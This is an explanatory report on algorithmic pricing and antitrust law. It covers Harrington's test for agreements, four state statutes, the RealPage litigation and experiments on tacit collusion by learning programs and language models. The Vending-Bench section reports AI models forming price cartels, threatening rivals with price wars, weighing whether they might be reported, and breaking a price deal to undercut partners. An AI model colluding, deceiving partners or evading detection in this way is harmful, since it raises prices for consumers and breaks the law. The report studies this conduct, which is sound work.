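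The Third Circuit took a different view, writing that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of such sensitive information in circumstances like these. Harrington is right that competitors need not see the data, but the data can still help them set prices. A better test of the firm's motives is whether it could have bought a comparable product that kept its data separate. If it could, its choice of the pooled product needs an explanation, but the choice reveals much less if all the good forecasting products pooled their customers' data.

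### Harrington's test

Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, proposed looking for evidence of an agreement in prices. The test is whether the average price charged by the software's users rises as a larger share of competitors adopts it. Harrington's model predicts that this average will rise if the firms agreed to adopt the software, and stay the same if each firm decided independently. After he began the study, a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company retained him.

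In the model, many similar sellers face demand that is sometimes strong and sometimes weak, and only sellers with the software can adjust their prices to match. With the numbers from the two-seller example, a seller's average weekly sales are 100 − 2 × its own price + the average price of its rivals, and each unit costs 10. Without the software, every seller charges 40.

Now suppose that a share *s* of the sellers agree to adopt the software, and its developer designs it to maximise their combined profit. A seller that raises its price by 1 alone loses two sales. If the whole group raises its prices by 1, each member wins back *s* of a sale, because that share of its rivals has become more expensive too. A larger group therefore loses fewer customers when it raises prices. If *p* is the group's average price and *n* is the price that the other sellers charge, Harrington's formulas become:

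p = (120 − 10s + (1 − s)n) / (4 − 2s)

n = (120 + sp) / (3 + s)

Solving the two equations together gives the prices in the middle columns below.

| Share using the software | Users' average price if they agreed | Other sellers' price if users agreed | Everyone's average price if users decided independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.2 | 40.2 | 40 |
| 50% | 45.1 | 40.7 | 40 |
| 75% | 49.2 | 41.8 | 40 |
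| 100% | 55 | none left | 40 |

The result in the last column arises because a developer can charge a customer at most the difference between the customer's profit with the software and without it. Suppose the software makes everyone else charge 55. A seller that also uses it and charges 55 earns 2,025 a week, while one that refuses can charge 43.75 and earn about 2,278. The high price makes refusing more profitable than subscribing, which reduces what the developer can charge. When sellers decide independently, the developer therefore does better to keep the average price at 40 and sell them the ability to respond to demand, rather than raise every user's price.

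This changes if the sellers have agreed that either all of them adopt the software or none does. A seller can no longer refuse the software while the others use it and charge 55, so it compares everyone charging 55 with everyone charging 40. The developer can then charge more for software that raises prices. Harrington notes that a developer could create this situation by contracting to supply the software only if enough competitors sign up. A fee that falls as more competitors join could have a similar effect but be less obvious. Such terms would also be evidence of an invitation to act together, whatever happened to prices.

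Harrington considered two other signs of an agreement: non-users' prices rising as more firms adopt the software, and users charging more than non-users. Both appear in the table, but he considers them less reliable. Non-users may take time to notice that they can raise their prices. Users may charge less than non-users, even in a cartel, if firms with low costs are more likely to buy the software.

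An economist running the test needs to know who used the software, what they charged, and what else affected prices. Adoption must also vary over time or between markets. The test cannot work with only two sellers, because an agreement requires both to adopt the software, which leaves no smaller group to compare.

Two studies found the pattern the test is meant to detect. Harrington reports that Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol markets and found that users' average prices were higher when more stations adopted the software. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, as expected from better forecasting. They also found evidence that wider use could raise rents for both users and non-users. Software can therefore improve a landlord's pricing and weaken competition at the same time.

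The sample must include a typical mix of strong and weak demand. In the model, even independent users' prices respond more strongly to demand when more sellers have the software. Suppose the demand figure is 80 in half the weeks (weak demand) and 120 in the other half (strong demand), instead of 100 throughout. In strong weeks, independent users charge about 45.7 when a quarter of sellers have the software and 48 when three-quarters do, but their average over all weeks is 40 in both cases. An economist who studied only strong weeks would see prices rise with adoption and could wrongly conclude that the sellers had agreed.

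Differences between firms can instead hide an agreement. If high-cost firms adopt the software first, users' average price starts high and falls as lower-cost competitors join. The test also fails if all the firms have agreed to fix prices whether or not they use the software, because the cartel does not grow as more firms adopt the software.

The developer might also raise prices without its customers' knowledge, which Harrington recognises as a separate source of harm. In his model, a developer selling to independent firms would reduce its own income by doing so. But a real developer may misjudge what its customers will pay, or the customers may not realise that they could earn more by dropping the software. Prices would then rise as more firms adopted it, even though the customers had agreed to nothing. Proving a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers, would still require evidence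 of what they knew.

If a court gives the plaintiffs access to the software, they can audit it instead of relying only on past prices. An economist would vary the adoption rate while holding demand constant and see what prices the software recommends. If a higher adoption rate raises the recommended prices in most demand conditions, Harrington considers it likely that the developer designed the algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement. Where the data are public, plaintiffs could run the price test earlier and include the results in their complaint, before the defendants have handed over any documents.

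## Statutes aimed at common pricing algorithms

The Atlantic City guests still have to prove that the hotels agreed with one another. Four American states have passed laws that make such cases easier to bring or, in some situations, remove the need to prove an agreement. California, New York and Connecticut passed theirs in late 2025, and New Jersey followed in July 2026. The federal Sherman Act has not changed.

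Supporters of these laws say that agreements between users of the same software are too hard to prove. In its analysis of an earlier draft of the state's bill, a California Assembly committee wrote that algorithmic price-fixing is more efficient than older methods and even harder to detect, "let alone prove in court". The Las Vegas guests, for example, gave up their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another.

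### California: a broad definition and a narrow ban

California's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law, and applies to every market. It defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term.

A methodology doesn't have to involve a computer, so a formula on paper could count. Its two users don't have to be competitors. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that the competitor data can be public. The definition would therefore cover an ordinary repricing tool that several Amazon sellers use.

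AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm only if this is part of a contract, combination or conspiracy that violates the Cartwright Act, or if the person doing so coerces someone else to adopt the recommended price or term. An Amazon seller who only tracks its rivals' prices does neither. The coercion ban might apply to a company that forces franchisees to follow a shared tool, even if the franchisees have no agreement among themselves. The statute does not define coercion or specify what the person must know or intend.

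Lawyers doubt that the bans add much to existing law. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that they may not make any more conduct illegal, because a plaintiff still needs to show a conspiracy or coercion. That argument is convincing for the conspiracy ban, which covers only conduct that was already illegal. The coercion ban could go further if courts apply it to cases where there is no agreement.

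Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that lawmakers dropped the bill's proposed ban on algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data, and suggests that they worried about discouraging innovation.

The new pleading rule may matter more than the bans. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must now make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. The rule covers all conspiracy claims under the Act, whether or not they involve software. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the bill as prohibiting the same conduct as before but lowering the pleading standard. The rule gets more cases past the first stage, but plaintiffs must still prove the conspiracy later.

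AB 325 has applied since 1 January 2026. It does not state an effective date, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025) lists it as a non-urgency bill, so the state constitution's default rule applies. Under that rule, a bill that lawmakers pass before the recess in the first year of a session, and that the governor signs after the recess begins, takes effect on the next 1 January. The governor signed AB 325 on 6 October 2025.

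### New York: an agreement that one landlord can make

New York's law covers only rental homes. The text, which appears on the state senate's website as New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". To meet that definition, the software must do all of the following:

- collect past or current prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords or managers;
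- process that information with a computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm;
- recommend rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms.

A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets its rent based on such a recommendation is considered to have made an unlawful agreement. The state doesn't have to show that another landlord followed the software's advice, or that the landlords knew of each other.

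A separate provision covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing coordinating software. An agreement among the landlords could already violate the Donnelly Act, New York's antitrust law. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*, the new law also stops an outside company from doing for landlords what they could not do directly.

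The law's definition may not cover software that a management company such as Willow Bridge uses to pool data only from buildings it manages for competing owners. Under the definition, at least two of the landlords supplying data must not be "owned or managed by the same" landlord or manager. Willow Bridge's federal settlement forbids that kind of pooling, but other managers have not signed it.

### Connecticut and New Jersey: bans on using rivals' private data

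The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-1* (2025), a housing law, forbids using a "revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels. The term means software that analyses nonpublic competitor data, even if anonymous, to advise a landlord how much rent to charge or whether to leave a unit vacant. The law allows reports that publish combined figures on existing rents if they make no recommendations.

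Connecticut's statute requires neither an agreement nor any particular mental state, so a landlord could break the law even if its supplier had falsely promised to keep clients' data separate. But the section bans using the software, not selling it, so the supplier might not be liable. A Connecticut General Assembly (2025) analysis of an earlier bill put the civil penalties under the state's antitrust act at up to $100,000 for an individual and $1 million for a business.

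New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026) borrows New York's term "coordinating function" but defines it more broadly. Any one of these activities is enough:

- collecting nonpublic information from two or more owners for an algorithm that sets or recommends rents, lease terms or occupancy levels;
- setting any of these with an algorithm that uses another owner's nonpublic information;
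- setting or recommending them for two or more owners with the same or a very similar algorithm, in a way that facilitates "parallel pricing coordination".

The first two activities include training an algorithm on the information, regardless of the information's age. RealPage's federal settlement allows it to train models on other owners' leases once they are 12 months old, so software that complies with the settlement could still be unlawful in New Jersey.

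The third activity requires parallel pricing coordination, which the Act defines as a tacit or express agreement between owners on pricing, but it does not require private data. The definition includes agreements between a software company and several owners, so renters might be able to rely on separate licences like those that were not enough in the Las Vegas case.

The Act defines a tacit agreement as "mutual consent demonstrated without verbal or written communication". If a New Jersey court finds mutual consent in landlords' tacit collusion, the Act bans conduct that the Sherman Act allows. The Act's ban on parallel pricing coordination does not mention software, so landlords who set rents by hand could also be liable.

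A New Jersey landlord can break the law just by subscribing to a coordinator's service, even if the landlord rejects every recommendation. Information is nonpublic unless the public can get it free, so a paid market survey is nonpublic. Mixing public and nonpublic information makes all of it nonpublic. The Act's definition of an algorithmic device excludes spreadsheets that work without AI and need human analysis, but this exclusion would not cover a spreadsheet with an AI assistant.

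| | California | New York | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | All | Rental homes | Rental homes | Rental homes |
| Data | Competitor data, public or private | Data from two or more landlords or managers, with no privacy requirement | Nonpublic competitor data | Nonpublic data, except for the shared-algorithm rule |
| Terms besides price | Service, availability, output | Renewals, occupancy, other lease terms | Vacancies and occupancy | Occupancy and material lease terms |
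| Mental state | None stated for coercion | Knowing or reckless | None stated | None stated |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 15 December 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

All four laws cover more than price, which makes sense because a service can raise prices without recommending them. In the two-seller example, a service that told each seller to supply 45 units a week instead of 60 would raise the price to 55.

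Each law works through an existing state antitrust act. The attorney general and people injured by a violation can sue under all four acts. Connecticut's section is less explicit about private suits, because it refers only to its antitrust act's "investigation and enforcement provisions".

### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors, explain how Article 101 applies to algorithms. They create no new offence and do not bind the courts. A firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm just as it is for an employee or a consultant working under its control. Competitors who give sensitive data to a shared pricing tool may be exchanging information indirectly.

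The Commission must still prove an agreement or a concerted practice. Since a concerted practice is easier to prove than an agreement under American law, Europe may have less need for a new offence. The guidelines also define public information differently from New Jersey, by whether competitors and customers can get it equally easily and at the same cost. A survey that anyone can buy for the same fee might therefore be public in Europe but not in New Jersey.

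### Software that recommends lower rents

Critics argue that such laws can also apply to tools that help firms compete. For example, software that uses data from nearby buildings might advise a landlord with 20 empty apartments to cut rents by $100. Following that advice could violate New York's law, just as following advice to raise rents could. None of the three rental laws expressly exempts rent cuts.

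The laws could also favour large landlords. An owner of 20,000 apartments can train software on its own records, but an owner of 20 has too few records and may need other landlords' data to get an equally good forecast.

However, these laws are meant to avoid arguments about effects, and an exception for beneficial recommendations would bring those arguments back. Courts would have to work out what each landlord would have charged without the software.

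New Jersey's lawmakers gave stronger evidence that the state needed affordable housing than that pricing software had harmed renters. They found that the median rent for a three-bedroom apartment rose by 35 percent from 2021 through 2024, but this could have happened without any software. They also cited a software company's claim that its customers could "outperform the market" by up to 7 percent, which shows what the company promised landlords but is weaker evidence of how much renters overpaid.

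A law limited to private data would also miss some coordination. A pricing service could estimate each seller's demand from that seller's own sales and its rival's public prices. It could then recommend a price of 55 to both sellers without passing either seller's private data to the other. New York's law could apply to a similar service for landlords, but its broad definition of the data has caused problems in court.

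### RealPage's free-speech suit against New York

RealPage sued New York's attorney general over the state's rental pricing software law in November 2025, two days after settling with the Justice Department. *RealPage Sues Over NY Rental Pricing Software Law* (Perlman, 2025) reports that the company called the law unnecessary and said it violated the First Amendment. The state replied that it was regulating anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech, according to *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (MLex, 2026). RealPage argued that the state could not avoid the First Amendment by calling the law "antitrust".

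On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the attorney general from enforcing the landlord provision. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that she treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. New York therefore had to show a reasonable fit between the law and its goal. Caproni called the decision a "close call". *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

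The main problem was that the law covered public data. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) quotes the judge's example of a consultant who collects public information on local rents, evaluates it with software and recommends a rent. She read the law as forbidding a landlord from accepting that advice. New York could answer the objection by limiting the provision to nonpublic data, but it would then be less able to stop some coordination based on public prices.

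The injunction does not stop private plaintiffs from suing landlords, or the attorney general from enforcing the provision against those who help landlords agree. On 14 October, New York asked Caproni to reconsider. Monterose (2026), in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, reported on 28 October that RealPage had urged her not to. No decision had been reported by early November.

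Lowenstein Sandler thinks New Jersey's law may be harder to challenge because it focuses on nonpublic information and parallel pricing. Connecticut's law may also be harder to challenge because it focuses on nonpublic data. New Jersey's law could still be challenged because its definition of nonpublic information includes a market survey bought by a consultant, even if anyone else could buy it. California's definition of a common pricing algorithm includes those that use public data, but its bans apply only when there is also a conspiracy or coercion.

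New York has had more success defending a different law, which requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on the ground that the notice violated the First Amendment, but a federal judge dismissed the suit on 8 October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. A state can usually justify requiring a factual notice more easily than restricting commercial speech, so the ruling does little to help New York against RealPage. The Federation appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that would also hear any appeal from Caproni's injunction, and the New York Attorney General filed a *Brief for Appellee* (2026) in February.

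## Coordination that no one agreed to: learning algorithms and language models

The new state laws mainly target software that competitors share and data that passes between them. But prices might also stay high without any agreement when each seller runs its own software. Economists have long understood how people could keep prices high without agreeing to, and researchers have since tested whether software does the same, first with simple learning programs and then with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

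### Why a seller might leave the price at 55

In the two-seller example, each seller earns 2,025 a week if both charge 55 and 1,800 if both charge the competitive price of 40. A seller that undercuts a rival charging 55 earns about 2,278 a week until the rival reacts. Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the seller values profits in later weeks.

Let *d* be the value today of 1 of profit next week. If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 100 next week is worth 90 today, and the same profit a week later is worth 81. Suppose each seller will stay at 55 as long as the other does, but will return to 40 permanently after any price cut. The two choices are then worth:

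staying at 55: 2,025 + 2,025*d* + 2,025*d*² + … = 2,025 / (1 − *d*)

undercutting: 2,278 + 1,800*d* + 1,800*d*² + … = 2,278 + 1,800*d* / (1 − *d*)

Staying at 55 is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

which here is 253 / 478, or about 0.53. So tacit collusion can last if each seller values next week's profit at 53 percent or more of this week's. At ordinary interest rates the figure is above 99 percent, so most firms would pass easily unless they expected to leave the market soon.

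The formula leaves out much of what makes tacit collusion hard. It assumes that each seller sees a price cut within a week. If the rival takes ten weeks to notice, *d* must be at least 0.94. It also assumes that a seller can tell cheating from an innocent price cut, such as a response to lower costs.

The formula also does not explain how the sellers reach 55. A price of 50 is easier to maintain, since it needs a *d* of only 0.36, and the sellers could also compete at 40 forever. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call this kind of mathematics "an existence theory, not a selection theory". It identifies prices that could last but does not predict which one the sellers will choose. Researchers have therefore put pricing programs in simulated markets to see which prices they set.

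### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs compete using Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. Each program could set one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the price that would maximise the sellers' combined profit. It stored only both programs' prices from the previous period, which could form 225 possible pairs.

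For each pair, the program kept an estimate of how much each of the 15 prices would earn, now and later. That made 3,375 estimates. After each period, it updated the one for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit this period + *d* × best estimate for next period)

The learning rate, *a*, sets how much weight the program gives to new experience. In the main test *a* was 0.15 and *d* was 0.95. The programs first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked or instructed them to collude.

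The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of settings. Once the programs' behavior had stabilized, their average profit was 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the maximum. In the main test it was 85 percent of the way, which in the two-seller example would mean a profit of about 1,991 a week instead of 1,800.

High profits alone do not prove tacit collusion, because a program may charge too much only because it has not learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programs without memory, which could not punish a rival for cheating, restricted their output even more than programs with memory. They therefore tested for punishment directly. After the programs had settled on a price, the researchers forced one to undercut the other for a single period and watched how the other responded.

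When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program's price fell to about 1.54, not far above the competitive price of about 1.47. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its long-run profit. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which would not be expected if they were simply drifting back to their old prices.

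Two other tests support this interpretation. Programs without memory made only modest extra profits. The threshold for *d* in the researchers' market, worked out as in the two-seller example, was about 0.40. When they lowered *d* to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding to the 15 available prices. More sellers also made collusion harder, though the gain was still 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

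### Slow learning and artificial markets

With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle on a pricing strategy, which would take about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program set random prices for months while it learned.

A firm could train its program in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested this by giving trained programs new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

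The learning method matters too. Bichler and colleagues tested seven other methods, in every pairing, in a market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had prices close to cost. One method kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. It learned only from its own profits and took no account of the rival's price, so its high prices are not good evidence of punishment. Calvano and colleagues' programs still achieved a profit gain above 77 percent when buyers saw the products as identical, which suggests the method explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

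Real markets are also more complicated than the simulations. Calvano and colleagues added changing demand, unequal costs and new competitors, but only one at a time. They did not test lasting cost changes that affect only one firm, which would make it harder to tell whether a rival was cheating.

### What happened at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for similar effects in a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but there was no public record of which ones used it. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices, most of which occurred around 2017.

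As with landlords, stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors reported that the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. An increase of that size would raise a station's margin from 8 cents a litre to just over 10.

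The comparison with stations that had no competitors is the strongest part of this evidence. Better forecasting should have helped those stations too, but their margins did not rise, which suggests that the software weakened competition.

But the study could not show how it did so. The researchers observed prices, not the programs' instructions, and could not force a price cut to test for punishment, as Calvano and colleagues had. Two neighbouring stations might also have bought software from the same supplier, and a common pricing method could then explain the higher margins even if neither program had learned to react to the other.

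### Two copies of GPT-4 and a change of wording

Language models avoid slow learning because they come already trained on large amounts of text, and a manager can give them instructions in ordinary English. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set prices for two competing sellers in a simulated market based on Calvano and colleagues' market.

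Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, the researchers gave each seller's model its unit cost, its recent sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods. The model also received the notes it had written in the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and chose a price. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also using software, and the models could not send messages to each other.

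The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority, but they differed in a few lines. One told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that it would typically sell more by charging less than its competitor.

The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the sellers' combined profit was 1.92. With the reminder about sales, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the two. With the warning about profitability, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above 1.92, and combined profits were close to the maximum. Models with either set of instructions answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price would typically sell more, so the difference in prices did not come from a difference in knowledge of demand.

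To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined the model's notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the model's next price by an average of 0.039. Replacing the notes with a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, but they show that the notes influenced prices and were not just explanations of them.

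The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. After a competitor's price had been 1 lower, a model's own price tended to be about 0.10 lower with the warning about profitability and about 0.02 lower with the reminder about sales. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a strategy that rewards high prices and punishes low ones. But sellers who aren't colluding also follow each other's prices. In the two-seller example, each seller's most profitable price falls by 0.25 when its rival's falls by 1. The notes about price wars make punishment a more plausible explanation, but a forced price cut would have been a better test.

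Fish and colleagues also tried to make the models less patient by telling them that earlier profit was always better than later profit. The threshold formula suggests that a sufficiently impatient seller should undercut, but the average price barely changed, and the models' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as before. Mentioning the future, even to make it less important, may have led the models to write more about it.

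In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the warning about profitability. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72, still well above the competitive price. A manager could easily write similar instructions with no intention of colluding. Asking the model would not necessarily reveal this risk. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

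### When the sellers' systems differ

In most of these tests, both sellers used the same model and instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They based their pricing agents on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and told some to maximise long-term profit and others to focus on the short term.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
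|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted language models | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on competitors' prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient language model and one Q-learning program that was still learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
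| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Instructions about patience affected prices here, unlike in Fish and colleagues' test. The wording may explain the difference, since telling a model to focus on the short term is a stronger instruction than telling it to prefer earlier profit. Prices were also lower when one seller was more patient than the other. A patient seller has little reason to keep its price high if its competitor is likely to undercut it anyway.

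Keppo and colleagues say their result for unequal data supports the theory behind the Justice Department's RealPage case. The support is limited because their experiment restricted one seller's access to its competitor's past prices, while the RealPage case concerned private lease data from many landlords. The result does support the broader point that sellers find it harder to coordinate when they cannot monitor each other. The weak result for a language model paired with a Q-learning program may also help explain why margins at German stations rose only when both competitors adopted software.

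How a firm uses a model can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in the market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller. In one arrangement, a model saw the full list of recent prices, including the competitor's, and chose a new price every period. Two sellers using this arrangement kept prices high. In another, the model saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, updated a plan that gave each possible price a probability. A program then drew prices at random according to those probabilities. Two sellers using this arrangement moved towards the competitive price.

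When the researchers mixed different arrangements, one seller sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it. The first seller occasionally lowered its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep their prices above cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling any of this collusion because the word has a specific legal meaning.

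### If one model advises both sellers

Two firms that ask the same language model the same question may receive similar answers because the same training shaped both answers. In the two-seller example, suppose a model tends to warn against price wars and recommends a price of 50 to each seller. Each would earn 2,000 a week instead of 1,800, without learning anything about the other's plans.

Each seller would still be tempted to undercut the other despite the shared advice, because it could earn about 2,113 by charging 42.50 while its rival stayed at 50. The price of 50 would last only if both sellers kept following the model's advice, perhaps because the advice also included a warning that undercutting would start a price war. An advisor that gives every client the same warning could therefore support tacit collusion without passing information between them.

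In the Q-learning experiment, programs lost most of their coordination when they were paired with new partners, but two copies of a language model have the same tendencies before they interact. If those tendencies include avoiding price wars, the sellers may reach high prices without a long period of trial and error.

But firms that share a model won't necessarily get the same advice, because language models can give different answers to the same question and firms will supply different data and instructions. Fish and colleagues tested a market in which one seller's model had the warning about profitability and the other's had the reminder about sales. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the reminder charged less than its competitor and earned more. That gives a firm a reason to write more aggressive instructions than its rivals do.

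Similar advice can also increase competition. If two supermarket chains ask where to expand and the model recommends the same city to both, shoppers there benefit. But advising each chain to concentrate on its home region divides the market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models chose how much of several products to sell, and ended up dividing the products between them without communicating directly.

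A good test of shared advice would compare sellers using one company's model with sellers using different companies' models of similar ability, and give all of them the same instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues' test of a larger and a smaller model comes close, and prices stayed almost as high as with two identical models. But since they based their agents on DeepSeek-R1, the result may be weak evidence about models from companies that train them differently.

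One firm's plans might also influence the advice another receives if the provider trains its model on clients' conversations. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment because the provider did not use their queries for training, but they left open how serious the risk would be elsewhere.

### Price deals in simulated vending businesses

The models in the pricing experiments could react only to prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, models can also e-mail, trade with and pay one another. Several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year.

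In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a later version agreed to another price deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It called the arrangement "collusion" in its notes and frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they broke the deal. These notes and threats are much clearer evidence of coordination than the price patterns in the other experiments, because they state both the deal and the punishment in words.

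Models differed in how readily they proposed such deals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

A deal does not always keep prices high. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent a bottle for the chance to take customers from both competitors. A seller charging 55 in the two-seller example has the same incentive.

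Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 had about $7,000, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 a balance of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to a separate test in which each model ran a business alone. The three models came from different companies, so competitors' systems can propose and accept price deals even when they run on different models.

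The simulations may exaggerate how often this would happen in a real business. Andon Labs judged the models by their final bank balance, which rewarded them for profit however they made it. Before accepting its deal, Opus 4.8 considered whether another participant might report it, then noted that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices by message. A model clearly instructed to obey competition law might behave differently. Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to avoid collusion affected its pricing, but the sellers in their experiment could not negotiate by e-mail.

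## How coordination comes to light

A company that had taken part told the authorities about the British poster deal, and the same happened with the Lithuanian discount cap. Journalists drew attention to RealPage. Guests' lawyers based their suits against the casino hotels largely on the software company's statements and published occupancy figures. How the American poster investigation began is not public.

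### GB eye's confession

On 16 July 2015 the CMA gave GB eye a provisional marker, which holds a firm's place as the first to confess while the firm gathers evidence. GB eye made an oral statement and handed over documents two weeks later. The CMA opened a formal investigation in September, interviewed three people from GB eye that month, and copied the company's digital files in October. On 1 December its officers searched Trod's premises and a private home. West Midlands Police carried out searches for the US Justice Department at the same time, so Trod could not learn of one authority's search from the other's.

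The deal lasted more than four years, and by mid-April 2011 at least six people at GB eye had sent or received e-mails about it. In one e-mail, Trod's manager called GB eye's online sales employee a liar and asked to meet the directors so that they could make the arrangement work. Anyone who received that e-mail could have reported the deal, but the investigation began only when GB eye confessed.

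The CMA's account of how the investigation started doesn't explain why GB eye came forward, but the timing suggests a reason. In April 2015, when the Justice Department announced the charge against Topkins, it asked anyone who knew of price-fixing in other wall décor products to come forward. GB eye approached the CMA about three months later. It sold posters and had its own deal to fix prices on Amazon, so it had good reason to fear that investigators would reach it next, or that Trod would confess first.

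From June 2010, shops that bought posters from GB eye complained that it was undercutting them on Amazon, and they wanted it to raise its prices. Shoppers had little reason to complain about the deal that followed, because two sellers charging £3.99 for the same poster look like ordinary competitors.

### What the American record leaves out

The Justice Department said Topkins's prosecution arose from an ongoing investigation of the online wall décor industry by its San Francisco office and the FBI. It did not say who or what had prompted that investigation.

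A separate lawsuit offers some hints. PYMNTS's *Justice Department Pursues First Case Of Online Price Fixing* identifies Topkins's employer as Art.com. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's March 2014 *Order Granting, in Part, Motion to Disqualify Counsel*, he and two partners sold Art.com an online poster business in 2012 and became its employees. Art.com suspended all three on 27 January 2014 and dismissed them the next day. Two days later, their lawyer claimed that the company had dismissed them in retaliation for whistleblowing. The judge did not describe what they had reported or to whom, and did not mention price-fixing. PYMNTS, relaying a local news report, says the dismissals followed questioning about "unspecified trade practices".

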